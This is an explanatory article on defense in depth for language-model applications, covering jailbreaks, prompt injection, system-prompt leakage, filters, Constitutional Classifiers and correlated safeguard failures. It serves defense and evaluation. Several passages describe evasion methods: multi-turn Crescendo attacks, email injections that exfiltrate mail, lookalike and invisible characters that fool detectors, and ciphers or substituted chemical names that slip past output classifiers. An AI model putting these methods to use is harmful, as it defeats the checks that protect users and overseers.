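# Layered safeguards for language model applications, and how they are attacked

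## The layers around a language model and what each one does

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Companies build these models into chatbots, search tools and office software, and increasingly into agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf, for example by sending email or running code. Companies want these applications to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon, and to take orders only from people entitled to give them. No single known mechanism does either reliably, so developers practice defense in depth, which means using several safeguards so that the failure of one is not enough to let harm through. The safeguard pipeline consists of the model and all the checks that a request and its answer pass through.

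The phrase "defense in depth" comes from military planning, where a defender who holds several lines can lose the first and still stop the attack. Nuclear engineers borrowed it for their barriers and backup systems, and computer security specialists later did the same. The usual picture is a stack of Swiss cheese slices, which the British psychologist James Reason made famous through his work on industrial and medical accidents. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens only when holes line up through every slice. Adding slices makes this less likely, provided their holes are not all in the same place. With language models there is a serious risk that they are, because several of the safeguards may themselves be language models with the same weaknesses.

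### Three things an application must resist

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. In April 2024 Microsoft contrasted a mild case, getting an assistant to talk like a pirate, with getting detailed instructions for a crime. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, which limits what the attack can gain. Microsoft explained in *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* (June 2024) that a jailbreak unlocks only what the model could already do with that user's credentials, so it does not give access to another user's files.

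In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of instructions that someone else has hidden in text the model reads, such as a web page or an email. These instructions divert the model from the user's task. A fairly mild example is the "Summarize with AI" button on some company websites, which gives the visitor's assistant an extra instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. They don't expose passwords, but they could bias the assistant's advice on health or money.

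The third threat is the extraction of secrets from the system prompt, the developer's instructions that the software places before the user's messages. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, gives a hypothetical example in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. A bank's chatbot has the daily transaction limit of $5,000 written into its system prompt. A customer who gets the chatbot to reveal that figure has learned little, but the bank is at risk if the prompt also contains a password or is the only thing enforcing the limit.

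Sources disagree about how jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. Microsoft (2024) treated injection through documents as one family of jailbreak, whereas Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, allow that jailbreaking can be a subclass of prompt injection. The difference that matters for defense is who the attacker is and what they can access.

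### One request, from sign-in to log

A customer might ask a hardware shop's chatbot which cleaning products they should never mix. The question is harmless, even sensible, but it uses most of the same words as a question from someone who wants to make a toxic gas.

Before any model reads a message, ordinary software checks whether the customer has signed in, how many requests the account has sent in the last minute, and which order records the chatbot may open for this person. These checks are based on identity and volume, not the meaning of the question, so a poisoner with a clean record passes. They add almost no delay, but they inconvenience honest people who must fill in forms or who reach a usage limit on a busy day. They are most useful against persistent attackers. Natanzi and Tang put throttling first among the defenses against an attacker who sends many queries and adjusts each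 to the last response.

The input classifier comes next. It is a separate, usually smaller model that scores the request as allowed or harmful. It receives the question but not the answer, so it has to predict what the answer will contain. That is hard for the question about cleaning products, which could lead to a safety warning or a recipe. If the classifier blocks it, the shop has a false positive, which is a harmless request that a safeguard stops. The classifier also adds its running time to the response, unless the developer runs it alongside the main model.

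A classifier can miss an attack because it receives too little text. In 2024 Microsoft described Crescendo, a jailbreak that needs only ordinary access to a chat and approaches its goal in small steps, usually in fewer than ten turns. No single message looks threatening. When Microsoft passed the whole conversation to its existing detectors, the attack became significantly less effective. This approach requires scoring more text at every turn.

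The third layer, the system prompt, is text that the model processes together with the user's message and any documents the application has fetched. Unlike the other layers, it checks nothing. The shop's developer might write that the chatbot should warn about dangerous mixtures and never explain how to produce one. Such an instruction can address the shop's own circumstances, which a general-purpose classifier cannot, and it adds only a little text for the model to process with each request. But it has to be applied by the same model that an attacker is trying to mislead.

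Developers can harden the system prompt against injection. Microsoft's method, Spotlighting, changes both the prompt and the outside text, so that the model can tell the two apart. Microsoft (2025) describes three versions:

- Delimiting puts a randomized marker before and after the untrusted text.
- Datamarking runs a special character through the whole of it, for instance between every two words.
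- Encoding rewrites it in a standard code that the model can read but that looks nothing like an ordinary instruction.

In each version, the system prompt tells the model not to obey instructions in the marked text. Microsoft reported in April 2024 that Spotlighting cut the success rate of such attacks from more than 20% to below what its tests could detect, with little effect on ordinary performance. That result covers only the attacks Microsoft tried. By 2025, the company classed Spotlighting as a technique that makes attacks less likely but does not rule them out. OWASP advises against relying on system prompts for strict control of a model's behavior.

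The model itself is the fourth layer. Safety training teaches it to decline harmful requests, and it has more context than any filter, including the standing instructions, the conversation so far and the documents. It can answer a customer's question with a warning, whereas a classifier can only pass or block the question. It cannot verify what people say about themselves or tell what the same person asked yesterday from another account. Refusal adds no separate delay, but an overcautious model, like an overcautious filter, turns away honest customers.

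Safety training can fail badly. In the spring of 2024, Microsoft tested a jailbreak it named Skeleton Key on seven models from six other companies, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. All seven complied fully with test requests on subjects from explosives to self-harm, and the attacker needed only normal access. Skeleton Key was therefore an early universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a whole subject area. An eighth model, GPT-4, resisted unless the attacker could write to the system prompt, which direct programming access permits but most finished applications do not. Those models are long out of date, but safety training still needs other layers around it, and users should have no way to edit the system prompt.

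An output classifier then checks the model's answer. This is easier than classifying the input, because a warning about cleaning products looks quite different from a recipe for toxic gas. But the classifier can't tell how the reader will use the text, and it will miss harmful information that someone has collected in harmless pieces over several conversations. The application must also either hold the answer back until the classifier has scored it, which makes the customer wait, or show the words as they arrive and risk cutting them off halfway.

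The last layer is the review of logs, hours or days later. Analysts and monitoring software can compare many conversations and accounts to find patterns that every earlier layer misses, but they cannot take back an answer that has already been sent. Review doesn't delay users, but it requires storage, staff and a defensible policy on reading customers' conversations, and it works only if the developer has kept the right records. Microsoft recommends keeping the conversation transcripts, the system prompt and the model's completions.

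This sequence suits a chatbot better than an agent. Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that input and output filters cover a model that takes one text and returns another, but not an agent with memory and tools. A hostile instruction can enter an agent's memory weeks before it has any effect, and a series of actions can cause harm even if the user authorized each one.

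### What Microsoft, Google and OWASP each add

The main published guidance agrees on the need for layers but differs in emphasis. Microsoft's posts from 2024 are mostly about jailbreaks. The one from early June asks developers to assume that any generative model could be jailbroken and to limit the damage in advance. It also says that a jailbreak's severity depends on the system. An offensive answer shown to one user is a limited incident, but the same technique is serious in a system that acts automatically. The Skeleton Key post turned this advice into a list of defenses: an input filter, a system message, an output filter and abuse monitoring. By July 2025 Microsoft was focusing on prompt injection, and it sorted its defenses by whether they prevent an injection, detect it, or keep a successful one from doing harm. The last group is the main addition, and Microsoft compares it to operating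 systems' long-standing protections against memory errors, which make bugs hard to exploit, on the assumption that programs will contain some.

Google's Secure AI Framework (2023) sets out six broad principles for organizations, such as extending existing threat detection to AI systems, but doesn't specify what to put in front of a model. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) is more concrete and describes how Gemini, Google's assistant, handles mail and documents. Classifiers check for hostile instructions, reminders around the content tell the model to keep to the user's task, the software removes external images and suspicious links, and some actions require the user's confirmation. Google also tells users when it has stopped an attack, which most lists of safeguards leave out.

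The 2026 update, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), adds an account of how Google maintains its defenses. Google keeps a catalog of attacks drawn from its own testers, automated attack tools, paid outside researchers and public reports. Another system generates variants of each attack, and Google uses some of these to retrain its classifiers and keeps others back for testing. It then runs simulated attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs with and without a given defense, which is a sound way to learn what that layer contributes. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often without giving rates, so outsiders can copy the procedure but cannot judge the result.

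OWASP, which represents practitioners rather than a vendor, ranks the risks to language model applications. OWASP (2026) published its current Top 10 for LLM Applications in August, with prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third. Excessive agency, which rose from sixth place, means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires. For the first time, the project also used a record of incidents to check practitioners' opinions. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, classified 6,639 of them, and gave the incident record a quarter of the weight in the ranking and a practitioner vote the other three quarters.

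Prompt injection would have dropped out of OWASP's top ten if the ranking had been based on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's explanation that few clean exploits reach a public database because teams fight injection hard. That may well be right, but the incident count can't establish it, since injections that nobody noticed would also be missing from the record. The practical advice doesn't depend on how often attacks succeed. It is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when somebody fools the model.

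### Checks that guess and limits that hold

That advice rests on the distinction between probabilistic and deterministic defenses, which Microsoft states most clearly. A probabilistic defense lowers the likelihood of an attack but may miss some instances. A deterministic defense guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even if the model behaves unpredictably. Classifiers, hardened system prompts and safety training are all probabilistic. This is partly because of randomness in the system, which is the reason Microsoft gives, but even a classifier that always gives the same text the same score can misjudge text it has not seen before.

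Deterministic limits are enforced by ordinary software outside the model. If an assistant has read-only access to a database, no wording can make it delete a record, because the database rejects the command. If a payment system requires a person's approval before releasing money, a misled model can request a transfer but can't complete it alone. OWASP recommends enforcing all such controls outside the model. It also recommends using separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access, each with only the privileges its task requires. Microsoft researchers have gone further with FIDES, which applies information-flow control. Roughly, the software labels text by its source, carries the label over to whatever the model derives from that text, and blocks sensitive actions that depend on an untrusted source.

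A deterministic defense guarantees only what its rule covers. Gavish counts quick pattern-matching fixes among Google's deterministic defenses, and these block the pattern every time, but they don't stop an attacker who changes the wording. Human approval is also weaker than it sounds, because the system always asks but the person may click without reading. Every limit that makes an assistant safer, such as preventing it from sending mail, also makes it less useful.

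Permissions do little to prevent harm that comes from the text itself, such as instructions for a weapon, because the attacker needs only an answer, not access to a database or payment system. Developers can rely on hard limits against injection and treat classifiers as extra protection, but defense against jailbreaks depends almost entirely on the probabilistic layers once a user has access to a model with the relevant knowledge.

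### An email assistant reads a hostile message

Suppose an assistant can search a user's mailbox, summarize messages and draft replies. An attacker could email the user hidden instructions telling the assistant to find messages about password resets and send their contents to the attacker. Microsoft outlined this scenario in April 2024, and *EchoLeak* (2025) documents a similar, real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security group Aim Labs reported to Microsoft.

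The first chance to stop a prompt injection sent by email comes before the assistant is involved. In July 2026 Microsoft added a check for prompt injection to its mail filter. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains that the filter quarantines such messages as phishing before they reach the mailbox. The filter is another classifier, so some messages will get past it.

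When a user asks for a summary of the morning's mail and one email contains hostile instructions, the account check passes because the user is genuine. The user's request is also harmless, so an input classifier can detect the attack only if it reads the email too. Google's classifiers for Gemini do this, and the application then withholds the whole answer, leaves out the bad message or carries on, depending on how much of the material contains hostile instructions. If the classifier misses the email, the markings in the prompt and the model's training may still lead the model to ignore the instructions.

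If they do not, the model searches the mailbox for password resets. An ordinary permission check allows this because the assistant works with the user's own rights, which cover all of this mail. A narrower permission, such as one that lets the assistant open only the messages it has to summarize, would end the attack here. Without one, the attacker still has to get the data out. An image loaded from the attacker's server could carry it, but Gemini does not display external images. A link could carry it if the user clicked. Gemini removes links that look suspicious, but this is again a guess, so a fresh address might survive. The assistant could also try to email the data, but in Microsoft Outlook, Copilot only drafts messages and the user has to press send.

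None of this protects the summary itself. Suppose the hidden instructions had only been to describe a forged invoice as already checked. The assistant needs no extra permission to write that, and an output classifier that looks for dangerous content would find nothing dangerous in it. The payment system would still wait for a person's approval, but that person would have just read that the invoice was fine. To catch the forgery, someone has to compare the invoice with the purchase records without going through the assistant.

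## Choosing and tuning the filters

Filters for language models range from a free web service that a developer can add in an afternoon to classifiers that a model's maker trains against a single danger. They detect different things, so a developer has to choose filters based on the threat. For example, a detector for hateful text won't catch an email containing instructions for an assistant to forward passwords. The developer must also set a threshold, the score above which the filter blocks a request. This is hard because harmful requests are very rare, and even a small error rate on harmless ones produces many false positives.

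### The defenses of 2023

In 2023 much research dealt with jailbreaks written by a program that adds a string of characters to a harmful request and keeps adjusting it until the model complies. The program needs an open model to test strings on, and the finished string usually looks like gibberish. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried three simple defenses. A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is according to a language model and blocks anything too improbable. It caught practically every attack string, but it also flagged about one in ten harmless prompts. Paraphrasing, in which another model rewords the request first, cut the attack success rate on Vicuna, a small model, from 79% to 5%, the same as with no attack, but lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 10–15%. Retokenization,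 which splits words into unusual fragments to break up the string, only cut the rate to 52% and made Vicuna slightly more likely to answer harmful requests that carried no attack string. Perplexity filters are much less effective against attacks in fluent prose. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings* (2024) found that the perplexity of its obscurely worded attacks overlapped with that of harmless prompts, so no threshold separates the two, and *MemPoison* (2026) found the same problem with text planted in an agent's memory. Most of the jailbreaks that Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) surveyed in *SoK* now manipulate the wording of whole prompts, so a perplexity filter is at best an extra signal that takes little computation.

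### General-purpose tools

OpenAI's Moderation API is the easiest classifier to start with. An application sends it text and receives a score for each of several categories of harm. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the current model, omni-moderation-latest, is free and accepts text and images but not audio. Its dated version is from September 26, 2024, according to OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers*. The model is based on GPT-4o, and OpenAI calibrated each score to reflect how likely the text is to belong to that category, which makes thresholds easier to interpret.

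The method behind the service comes from Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. Their classifier covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with separate scores for the most serious forms of the first three. Their main difficulty was finding harmful examples to label. Only 0.04% of the prompts they sampled involved self-harm and 0.017% involved threatening hate, or about four and two prompts in every 10,000.

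OpenAI found harmful examples through active learning, in which the existing classifier helps choose what people label next. The classifier scored a large sample of real traffic, and people then labeled some prompts picked at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. This turned up as many as 22 times more harmful examples. Where there were still too few, OpenAI had GPT-3 write some. Artificial examples also helped reduce a bias. An early version of the classifier rated the bare phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. To teach it that neither a group nor an insult is enough on its own to make a sentence hateful, the team added 69,000 sentences that applied the same insults to groups of people and to objects such as blankets.

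These categories describe what a text contains. None of them covers an attempt to override a developer's instructions or reflects the rules of a particular business. Meta's Llama Guard is more flexible on the second point because developers can supply their own categories. The original version was a fine-tuned Llama 2 model that labeled a text "safe" or "unsafe". *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the result depends on how well the model understands the categories it is given.

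OpenAI took the same idea further in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), with open-weight models that reason through the developer's written policy before classifying anything. The developer can change the policy without retraining the model. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI acknowledges classifiers trained on large sets of labeled examples still do better on complex tasks. Models like gpt-oss-safeguard therefore suit a new risk for which nobody has collected examples yet, provided that users can wait for the extra reasoning.

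Meta offers Prompt Guard to detect attempts to override instructions. The first version, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), looks for both jailbreaks and prompt injections. It has only 86 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, so running it on every document an assistant opens takes little compute. A companion tool, Code Shield, checks the code a model writes for security flaws. In April 2025 Meta released Llama Guard 4, Prompt Guard 2 and LlamaFirewall. LlamaFirewall is a framework for agents that combines Prompt Guard and Code Shield with an experimental check on whether an agent's reasoning still serves the user's goal.

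NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit for adding rules, called rails, around a model. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) divides them into topical rails, which keep a conversation on its subject, safety rails against harmful or false answers, and security rails against malicious code and risky outside programs. Developers write the rails in a small language called Colang. When a message arrives, the toolkit converts it into a list of numbers representing its meaning, finds the developer's most similar example, and follows the steps attached to it. A hardware shop could use this to give a fixed warning in reply to every question about mixing chemicals.

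A rail looks like ordinary program code, but it takes effect only if the toolkit matches the message to the right example, so it is a probabilistic defense. It can also be expensive, because the toolkit may call a language model several times for one message, and *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* (2024) found no control over the cost of a request. NVIDIA's own paper, *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), presents rails as a supplement to a model's training and tells developers to test them thoroughly before use.

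### Disguised text

A detector can do very well on familiar attacks and still fail when somebody changes how the letters look. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested this on six detectors, of which only Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield was a closed commercial service. They disguised each of 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks in twelve ways, for example with lookalike letters or invisible characters. An attacker only needs to be able to submit text. The table gives the share of attacks that each detector missed. For altered text, this is the average over the twelve disguises.

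| Detector | Injections missed, plain | Injections missed, disguised | Jailbreaks missed, plain | Jailbreaks missed, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% | 10% | 60% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70% | 0% | 73% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 1% | 88% | 0% | 92% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 62% | 77% | 1% | 51% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 16% | 20% | not tested | not tested |
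| NVIDIA NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect | not tested | not tested | 13% | 73% |

Vijil's detector was almost perfect on plain text and the worst of all on disguised text. Azure's 72% overstates the effect of the disguises, because the service had already missed 41% of the injections without them. Hiding text inside an emoji worked every time, whereas deleting random letters seldom did. Hackett and several colleagues work for Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, and they say that the effect of the altered prompts on the model behind the detector still needs more rigorous measurement. They offer a plausible explanation, which is that the main model has learned from far more varied text than the small detector, so it can often read a disguise that the detector can't.

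Hackett and colleagues also replaced the individual words that most influenced the detector's output. Azure doesn't reveal its confidence scores, so they used Protect AI's public detector to find those words. This made seven of eight methods work better against Azure's service for prompt injections, and the best success rate rose from 70% to 73%. Keeping scores secret is still sensible, but it protects less when an attacker can practice on a similar public model.

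Developers can counter disguised characters by normalizing the text before classifying it. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, for example, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) convert variant characters to standard ones using a Unicode rule called NFKC and remove zero-width characters before applying their hand-written rules. They do not measure how many attacks this stops. NFKC turns extra-wide letters into ordinary ones, but it doesn't change a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one, and it can't undo digits used as letters or text written backwards. Catching those disguises requires separate rules or disguised examples in the training data. Normalizing can also damage legitimate text, such as Persian, whose spelling uses a zero-width character. A developer can limit that damage by classifying both the original and the normalized version and blocking the request if either scores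 too high, but this requires a second run and produces some more false positives.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to defend against universal jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reason in *Constitutional Classifiers* that somebody without scientific training would need detailed and reliable answers to many questions in a row, which a universal jailbreak provides.

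The "constitution" lists, in ordinary language, what the classifier should block and what it should allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's shorter announcement of the work, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. The permitted categories are needed to limit how much harmless chemistry the classifier blocks. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every category, and other software translates them, rewords them and recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains the classifiers on this synthetic data and on harmless text from contractors. When a new threat appears, it can edit the list and generate new data instead of waiting for real examples.

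Anthropic trained the input classifier to block harmful requests and also attempts to agree on a code with the model, because a coded answer could look innocent to the output classifier. As the answer streams to the user, the output classifier estimates after each token (a word or part of one) the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given only what the model has written so far. If the estimate passes the threshold, the software stops the answer. During training, Anthropic gradually shifted from scoring each estimate separately to scoring the highest estimate so far. This matches real use, where a single estimate above the threshold ends the answer.

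The best-known results come from two different systems. Anthropic first invited outside red teamers, people who attack a system to test it, to try a prototype. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to offer to customers.

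The figures for added refusals and computation come from a later version, which covered only chemical weapons. It refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic, which was not a statistically significant increase in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and needed 23.7% more computation. The study measured its resistance to attack using only automated attacks. It blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model with safety training alone. This is a strong result, but a fixed set of attacks can't adapt to the defense as human attackers do.

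Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer of the prototype contributed, using a sample of the red teamers' prompts. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training and 14% with it. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate is low, probably because the red teamers had softened their questions to get past the classifiers. Even so, the classifiers lowered the rate much more than the safety training did. The exercise also exposed a fault outside the classifiers. The software sometimes sent users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had signaled it to stop.

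The software developer Simon Willison objected to the test's aim, since a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic's answer depends on how many steps an attacker must complete. The best red teamer got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If every step has a 60% chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten detailed answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But the red teaming showed that some steps are harder than others, and an attacker may find some of the missing ones in a library. The calculation supports giving priority to universal jailbreaks, but partial ones can still do harm.

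In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but then four participants did. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak, another had a borderline case, and the other two had used methods that were not universal. The system therefore failed by Anthropic's own standard, although the conditions favored the attackers. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which someone making a real weapon could learn only by trying the recipe, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. The successful methods included ciphers and harmless substitutes for the names of chemicals, both of which exploit the fact that the output classifier checks the answer without seeing the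 question.

### Reading both sides of the conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with two weaknesses of the older system. An attacker could scatter fragments of a harmful request through an innocent text and have the model reassemble them, or have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". These attacks make the model less competent, but by varying amounts. On a test of graduate-level science, one attack lowered accuracy from 74% to 32% and another lowered it to 49%, so attackers may well find others that reduce it less.

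Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. An answer about food flavorings is much more suspicious when an earlier message explains the code. Red teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, less than half the rate. A vulnerability counted as serious if it got substantial answers to more than five of eight questions. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the two classifiers it replaced.

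To save computation, the team put a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier. The smaller one checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total, to the larger one. Because it only escalates and never refuses, it can raise many false alarms without users noticing. The two together used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, partly because of newer models and better engineering, and red teamers found serious vulnerabilities at about the same rate. None of them found a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the bounty program did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

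In the final version a linear probe replaces the smaller classifier. While a language model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations, which the software normally discards. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a stands for the activations at the current token, w for the weights, b for a constant, and σ for a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training averages the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't get a whole answer flagged. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

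The probe also makes different mistakes than a separate classifier does. On red-team data, its scores agreed less closely with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone. The finished system escalates about 5.5% of traffic and then decides using a weighted sum of the two raw scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

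The system uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation when guarding Claude Opus 4. In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, red teamers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. This was the lowest rate of any version, but they found only two serious vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier, so the difference between the two could be due to chance.

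The refusal rate of 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the system flagged during a month-long trial alongside the real service, so it includes any requests that deserved blocking. Anthropic compares it with the 0.38 points of a year earlier. But in the team's side-by-side comparison, the older type of system refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the version with two separate classifiers refused 0.036%, less than the final one. The probe's largest benefit was its lower cost.

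### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a service receives one million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter with a 1% false positive rate blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, while one with a 0.05% rate blocks about 500. Requiring stronger evidence before blocking a request normally lets more harmful requests through as well. The detection rates below are illustrative assumptions and do not describe any product.

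| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,999 | 500 |
| Detection rate (assumed) | 95% | 80% |
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 80 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 20 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 0.9% | 14% |

At a 1% false positive rate, a filter that sounds 99% accurate is wrong about more than 99 of every 100 requests it blocks, because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones. The lower rate avoids wrongly blocking about 9,500 users a day but lets through 15 more harmful requests. Most companies would accept that tradeoff for insults but might not for weapons, and Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The Gandalf study found that some defenses also make answers worse for users without blocking anything.

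The misses matter more if the same person can try again. If each attempt were detected independently, someone who made five attempts would get at least one past the filter 23% of the time at the assumed detection rate of 95%, and 67% of the time at 80%.

Even 95% may be optimistic. Akinrele and Gowda tested detectors on an unfamiliar collection of harmful prompts. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best one caught about 46% of them, which would mean about 54 misses a day in the example. They also tested a ready-made scanner on a set whose harmless prompts were designed to resemble attacks. At the same false positive rate, it caught none of the attacks. That scanner runs version 2 of Protect AI's detector, which held up best against disguised characters, so doing well on one kind of test doesn't mean a detector will do well on another.

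Escalation makes the choice easier. If the service in the example sent 5.5% of its traffic to a second classifier, as Anthropic's does, that classifier would check 55,000 exchanges a day and might block only 500. The first classifier can then flag exchanges liberally, because the second one's threshold determines how many users are refused. A developer can set both thresholds by running the filters on real traffic for a few weeks without blocking anything and having people read a sample of what they flag. This gives a fair estimate of the false positives but a poor one of the misses, because a random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests would probably contain no harmful ones.

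## Testing whether the layers hold together

Suppose two layers each miss 5% of attacks. If they fail independently, so that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely, both miss the same attack 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Now suppose that a shared weakness, such as a language neither layer handles well, defeats both in 2% of cases, and that the 5% applies to the rest. The joint miss rate is then

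P = c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂ = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 2.2%

Here c is the share of attacks that exploit the shared weakness, and p₁ and p₂ are the layers' miss rates on all other attacks. A common-cause failure occurs when one weakness defeats several layers at once. In this example, the shared weakness lets through about nine times as many attacks. A third layer with the same weakness would lower the rate only to about 2.0%.

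### How often safeguards fail together

Developers rarely know c in advance. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use a more general formula, which needs only each layer's overall miss rate and the correlation ρ between their misses:

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers each miss 5% of attacks, a correlation of 0.4 between their misses raises the rate at which both miss from 0.25% to 2.15%. This calculation applies only when both layers check the same text, not when an attacker rewrites the text for each layer or when one layer changes what the next one receives.

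To measure the correlation, Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna, a small model with weak safety training, and ran an automated attack that adapted to each safeguard separately. Excluding the strongest safeguard, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Most of this overlap arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others regardless of the safeguard, rather than because the safeguards shared a weakness. Even with no safeguards, two runs of the same attack on Vicuna had a correlation of 0.62.

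Results for the assembled pipeline are more useful to a developer than results for separate layers. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six of the safeguards together, 57% of attempts succeeded. This was higher than the 47% expected from separate tests, which is the share of attempts that beat each of the six alone. The full set of seven also refused 83% of harmless requests, although only 60% had been refused by at least one layer tested alone. Some layers reword the prompt or add instructions to it, which can produce refusals that no single layer would cause.

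Strong defenses are hard to assess this way because a correlation can be calculated only if both layers sometimes fail. The strongest safeguard, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, let through just 9 of 300 attempts, too few to compare with another layer's misses. On Llama 2, a model that refuses more readily, all seven layers together let through none of 300. The true rate could still be as high as about 1%, and the result can't be used to identify which layers share a weakness. A low failure rate may also depend on the choice of attack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed had a language model reword the requests instead, 58 of 300 attempts got past the same classifier, with about a thirtieth as many tries per request.

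Layers that work in different ways can fail almost independently. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on AI agents using 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. Both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time if their errors were independent, but they did so 5.2% of the time. A set of hand-written rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one judge, almost exactly the rate expected if their errors were independent. Using judges from different companies helped little.

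Yang's test did not include an attacker who adapted, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection they had not been written for. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's own miss rate fell from 13.4% to 10.0%, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. A proposed layer is therefore best judged by how many attacks it catches that the existing layers let through.

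### Players who learn from each refusal

People adapt more inventively than most attack programs. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams built defenses to keep a model from revealing a secret in its system prompt, then attacked one another's defenses. Teams submitted 72 defenses, and the organizers accepted the 44 that left the model useful for other tasks. Attackers extracted the secret in only 4% of their 137,063 chats, but they broke every one of the 44 defenses at least once. Several teams succeeded by guessing that their rivals had built defenses like their own. Persistence within a chat also helped. Attackers sent four or more messages in 15% of successful chats, compared with about 6% of unsuccessful ones.

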